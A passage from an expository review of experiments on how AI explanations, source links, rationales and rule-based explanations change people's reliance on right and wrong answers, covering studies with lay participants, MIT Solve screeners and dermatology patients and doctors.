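Links to sources also let people compare an answer with other text. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources without an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Sources with an explanation also raised acceptance of right answers, but lowered acceptance of wrong ones by only about 1 point.

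Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of right answers from 73.4% to 79.9%, but also raised acceptance of wrong ones from 68.2% to 76.9%. Assuming people behave the same way with any model, the explanation would improve their overall accuracy if the model was right more than about 57% of the time. Theta was right only half the time, so the experiment favours sources alone more than a test with a current model might.

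Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and only 45 opened one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but did not open them. People who open sources may be more careful in other ways, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. The sources in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of those that language models supply.

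In *Trust Me on This* (2026), Łajewska and Balog tested explanations of answers from retrieval-augmented generation. Crowd workers saw two answers to the same question and chose the one they trusted more. One answer drew on relevant documents that covered the question well. The other covered only one aspect of the question, or came from the language model's memory with no documents. The workers then saw the same pair with an explanation of each answer and chose again.

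The explanations listed the supporting passages, linked each statement to a passage, or described what the answer left out. The workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. Linking each statement to a passage changed the most choices from the worse answer to the better one (27, compared with 23 and 19 for the other two types).

This is a large effect, but the explanations were always truthful about the worse answer. In one kind, the worker read that the answer had "no traceable origin". The result shows that people respond to an accurate warning. A bank's system could give such a warning when it has found no documents, but not when it has misread a relevant one without detecting the mistake. The evidence also comes from only 21 workers, six of whom supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. The workers chose which answer to trust and did not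 have to decide whether a single answer was right.

Some workers preferred the worse answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. Others ignored sources when the question was a matter of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best. A loan officer checking a written policy would have more reason to look at the sources.

### Errors that a reader can see

Three of the 12 wrong explanations in the experiment by Kim and colleagues contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share just under half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones (p = 0.002).

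The researchers did not add these contradictions on purpose, so the three questions may have differed from the other nine in some other way. Without any explanation, people accepted about 73% of wrong answers, so a contradictory explanation was only slightly better than none. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes another experiment that used an assistant called Theta. In that experiment, consistency affected several measures of reliance, such as confidence, but had no reliable effect on accuracy.

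People notice some faults in reasoning. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people short factual answers with step-by-step reasons, and put a factual or logical mistake into half of the reasons. People accepted 94% of the answers with sound reasons and 86% of those with faulty ones.

Accepting fewer answers with faulty reasons is not always an improvement, because the answers may still be correct. In the example that Sun and colleagues print, the answer correctly says that Miami is not on the American West Coast. The faulty version of the reasons places Miami in California but still reaches the same conclusion. The experiment shows that people use the reasons to judge the answer, but not that this improves their decisions.

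People were also influenced by expressions of confidence or doubt, which gave them nothing to check. They accepted 96% of the answers when the reasons ended with a remark such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", and 84% when the remark expressed doubt. The researchers chose these remarks without regard to whether the reasons were sound. The remarks had a somewhat larger effect than putting a real mistake into the reasons, so a language model that sounds confident could easily cancel out the benefit of reasons that people can check.

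Sun and colleagues also tried showing the reasons after a delay, or only when a person clicked a button. Neither made a significant difference. This is some evidence against the proposal, from the apartment-price research, that hiding a model's workings until someone asks for them would help. However, the factual questions were easy, and people accepted about nine answers in ten in every format, which left little room for improvement. Participants said they wanted separate steps so they could see "at what step the answer is going in the wrong direction".

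### How rules compare with the explanations that helped

A rule is short, so it avoids the extra confidence that a long explanation can give readers. But the statements in the experiment by Li and colleagues were also short and did not help, while the sentences about each LSAT option were about as short and may have helped a great deal. A short explanation is easier to read, but readers still need information that bears on whether the answer is right.

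Rules are also easy to check in one sense, because an officer can quickly compare "balance above 60% of the limit" with an applicant's file. The account that explanations help by reducing the effort of checking predicts that people will do this more often than they would check a page of prose. What they learn depends on where the rule came from. If the rule is in the bank's written policy and no exception applies, the comparison shows whether the policy allows the loan. If a program found the rule by testing the language model, the comparison shows only that the model usually gives this answer in such cases.

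A policy rule can also have a source. Most people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a link, so a bank could show the relevant sentence of the policy beside the rule, letting the officer compare the two without leaving the page. A rule about the language model's behaviour has no such source document, but the bank could show how often the rule had held in tests.

The biggest difference between rules and the most helpful explanations may be that a single rule usually supports only one answer. An anchor supports only the model's prediction, and a rule list points only to the line that decided the case. Both are one-sided, like the explanations that made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

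A rule-based explanation could show rules that count against a model's answer as well as rules that support it. Suppose a language model says that a bank's policy forbids a loan because the applicant's balance is above 60% of the limit. The screen could show that rule with every other rule about balances, including one that allows higher balances for secured loans. An officer who knows the loan is secured could then see the mistake. This would resemble the comments on every LSAT option, but it would work only if the rules shown included the exception. It would also take longer to read, and an exception that did not apply might make the officer doubt a right answer.

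Rules can mislead people even when every statement in them is true. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that people often infer more from a statement than it logically implies. For instance, "the applicant meets one of the conditions for approval" is true of an applicant who meets one condition out of five, but an officer might think that one is enough. A formal checker would accept the sentence. Chan and colleagues suggest using language models to look for such misleading conclusions, because the models tend to draw the same unsupported inferences as people.

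Showing a rule beside an answer may also mislead people about where the answer came from. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine of them thought its explanations at least partly described how it had reached its answers, especially when it gave sources or numbered steps. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, rejected this. A rule looks even more like part of a calculation than prose does, so a bank that takes its rules from the policy should tell officers that the rules describe the policy, not the language model.

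## Studies with clinicians and working evaluators

Most participants in the laboratory experiments were students or online workers with no professional knowledge of the cases. People who judge such cases at work may notice more mistakes and be harder to persuade. Researchers have tested this with evaluators who screened health projects and with doctors who diagnosed skin disease.

### Screening health projects

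MIT Solve runs yearly competitions for projects that address social problems. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues describe an experiment with 48 entries to its 2024 competition on health equity. Seventy-two experts and 156 community screeners made 3,002 decisions about whether entries should advance to the next round. They all used the same written criteria, some factual and some requiring judgment.

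GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each entry and named the criteria behind each failure. Screeners worked without AI, with the recommendation alone, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of these three conditions.

Screeners with AI failed entries 9 percentage points more often than screeners without it. When GPT-4 failed an entry on a factual criterion, adding the rationale did not significantly change how often screeners followed the recommendation. On criteria that required judgment, they followed it 12 percentage points more often with the rationale than without.

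A likely reason is that screeners can look up a fact in the entry but can't determine from it whether an idea is original enough. Records of mouse clicks are consistent with this explanation. When GPT-4 failed an entry on a factual criterion, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had the rationale. The rationale may have shown them what to check, but screeners who already doubted the recommendation may also have clicked more.

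A named criterion is also the closest thing to a rule in this experiment, since "This entry fails because it has no evidence of safety" works much like a line in a rule list. But no condition tested the criterion separately from the recommendation, so we can't tell whether naming it helped.

### More compliance without better decisions

Screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's 54% of the time without AI and about 75% of the time in both AI conditions, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the paper's 2026 revision by the software company Okoone. If overall agreement was so similar with and without the rationale, the extra compliance must have been concentrated in certain recommendations, and these were mainly recommendations to reject.

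The versions of the paper differ on whether people who saw the rationale made better decisions than people without AI. In the 2025 conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, AI recommendations improved screening decisions both with and without a rationale, and the rationale added no further improvement. In the 2026 revision, which Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, recommendations improved decisions only when they came without a rationale.

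The later result should take precedence, but it is weaker than it sounds, because one condition can show a clear gain over unaided screening and another no clear gain even if the two differ only slightly. Both versions support the narrower conclusion that the rationale made people more compliant without improving their decisions.

The rationale also changed which mistakes people made. They rejected more entries that the expert panel would have advanced, and passed fewer that it would have rejected. Suppose GPT-4 recommends rejecting 100 entries and is right about 70 of them. With invented figures, the screeners might respond like this:

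| | Recommendation alone | With a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Right rejections followed (of 70) | 56 | 61 |
| Wrong rejections followed (of 30) | 18 | 23 |
| Recommendations followed (of 100) | 74 | 84 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 68 | 68 |

With the rationale, evaluators reject five more weak entries but also five more promising ones. Accuracy stays the same, but discrimination falls from 20 points to about 10. The researchers use the term "productive override" for correctly refusing a wrong recommendation. In a pass-or-fail decision, this is the same as error recovery, and the number of these overrides in the example falls from 12 to seven.

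Whether this matters depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. For a competition looking for unusual ideas, rejecting a good one is a serious loss, whereas a bank checking payments for fraud may want extra caution. The researchers suggest testing a screen that gives reasons both to accept and to reject, similar to the two-sided explanations Palod and colleagues tested.

### Four experts as the right answer

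Nobody knows which of the 48 projects will succeed, so the researchers compared screeners' decisions with the judgment of experts (four of them, according to Okoone). A wrong rejection therefore means that the screener disagreed with the panel, which may itself have been wrong. If its members favoured conventional projects, for example, a screener who spotted an excellent but unconventional one would count as mistaken. Lane and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of a creative idea is hard to measure even after someone has carried it out.

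The small number of entries is a further limit. Each entry received about 63 decisions on average, so changing the panel's verdict on one entry would change whether about 2% of all decisions counted as correct. Wrong rejections can come only from entries that GPT-4 failed and the panel would have passed. If there were few of these, unusually persuasive rationales for two or three could account for much of the increase in wrong rejections.

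### Lay people and skin cancer

Medical diagnosis offers a firmer standard of correctness. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) reports two experiments. In one, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An image classifier gave its prediction and confidence, and was right about ten of the 12.

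Some participants also saw a heatmap, similar images, or an explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images. GPT-4V had to explain the classifier's prediction even when the prediction was wrong. Half the participants made their own decision before seeing the prediction, and the other half saw the prediction first.

The table shows how much AI help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points:

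| Shown with the photograph | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction and heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prediction and GPT-4V's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

GPT-4V's explanations produced the largest gain when the classifier was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. The loss was significantly larger than with the prediction alone (p = 0.035), but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four formats.

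Because there were only two possible answers, these changes also measure how much more often people accepted the predictions. Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding explanations raised acceptance of right predictions by 4.8 points and of wrong ones by 6.5. The explanations made people follow the classifier more often overall but did not help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

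The overall gain therefore depends on the classifier being right most of the time. If people reacted the same way to any classifier, the explanations would improve on the prediction alone only when the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time. The threshold was almost the same in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, which used factual questions and a different language model.

When the classifier was wrong, the explanations also weakened the match between people's confidence and their accuracy (p < 0.001). DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that the explanations often made people more confident in a wrong answer.

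### A checklist that did not help

Doctors check for melanoma by looking for asymmetry, irregular borders, several colours and a large diameter. GPT-4V's explanations often used such criteria. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation given was that one half did not match the other. Asymmetry is a warning sign, but some harmless moles have it too. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely included made-up signs, but frequently relied on ones that were unclear or only partly present.

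These explanations are more like written policy rules than most prose is, because they use public criteria that doctors apply. They still misled people, perhaps because the criteria take skill to apply. A loan officer can check whether a balance is above 60% of the limit, but someone without training may not know how irregular a border has to be to count. The 2HELPS2B seizure score also takes skill to apply, so a language model could add up the points correctly and still give the wrong risk if it misread an EEG pattern.

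The experiment does not isolate the effect of the checklist, because nobody saw the criteria without the prose around them. Xu and colleagues also note that their prompt may have made GPT-4V sound more confident.

### Whether doctors resisted wrong advice

In the other experiment, 153 primary care doctors with an average of six years' experience diagnosed skin diseases from 12 photographs, entering up to three diagnoses for each. A second classifier was right on about 9.5 of the 12 photographs on average.

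This task was much harder. Without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. AI help raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 points with GPT-4V's explanation, but the difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.268).

Wrong predictions hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors resisted bad advice. This is weak evidence, because doctors who were right 11.5% of the time had little accuracy to lose. A doctor who switched from eczema to the classifier's prediction of Lyme disease, when the patient had neither, would have followed bad advice without becoming less accurate. A better measure would be how often doctors adopted the classifier's wrong diagnosis.

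Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, whose only correct answers were on photographs that the classifier got right. This count has the same problem. A doctor who ignored the classifier and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of also being wrong on all of the roughly 2.5 photographs it got wrong. A lay person who ignored it and was right 70% of the time on the easier task would have about a 9% chance of being wrong on both of the photographs it got wrong. The label is therefore much weaker evidence of deference in doctors than in lay people.

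There is better evidence that the explanations helped doctors judge their own answers. The correlation between doctors' confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with GPT-4V's explanations and 0.08 without AI (p = 0.018). The paper calls this calibration, but a correlation is closer to what Fleming and Lau call sensitivity. When the classifier was wrong, GPT-4V's explanations still improved the match between confidence and accuracy, whereas the other types of explanation weakened it.

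Seeing the classifier's prediction first may have made doctors more dependent on it. Among doctors given GPT-4V's explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the prediction came first. But the study split 153 doctors among eight conditions, or about 19 in each, so the difference is about four people. Final accuracy was similar in both orders. A hospital could still reasonably ask doctors to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so that it knows when the AI changed a doctor's mind.

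### What expertise changes

The lay people and the doctors did different tasks, so comparing them cannot show what medical training adds. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the classifier more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong, and a larger share of them were deferential (p = 0.037). This supports the idea that knowledge protects people, but some of the difference may again arise because students know less and would misjudge more of the cases the classifier got wrong even without its influence.

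Other studies of doctors are less reassuring about their resistance to misleading advice, or show no clear effect of experience. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models made physicians more accurate but also misled them. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), dermatologists were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone (p = 0.013), and more experienced dermatologists did not benefit more or less than others. These explanations came from an image classifier, not a language model.

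In the MIT Solve experiment, experts and community screeners responded to the rationale in much the same way. However, the researchers counted people as experts if they worked for MIT Solve, funded it or reviewed for it, so an expert might know little about the medical problem that an entry addressed. The comparison is therefore better evidence about familiarity with screening than about the kind of knowledge a doctor uses to reject a diagnosis.

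Expertise may still have changed how people worked. Léonard Boussioux, one of the researchers, says in Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat* that experts examined GPT-4's suggestions more critically and looked for proof, but usually agreed in the end. As a result, the AI did not speed up the evaluation. Closer scrutiny is useful only if it leads experts to reject more wrong recommendations, and their agreement with GPT-4 does not show whether it did.

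If expertise does protect people, AI could gradually weaken that protection. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) warns that junior staff may lose the routine work that develops their judgment. Experienced screeners have learned from reading hundreds of weak entries. If AI rejects those entries first, new screeners may never learn to recognise a wrong rejection. Neither the MIT Solve experiment nor the dermatology experiments could detect this, because they tested people who had already learned their skills and did not follow them over time.
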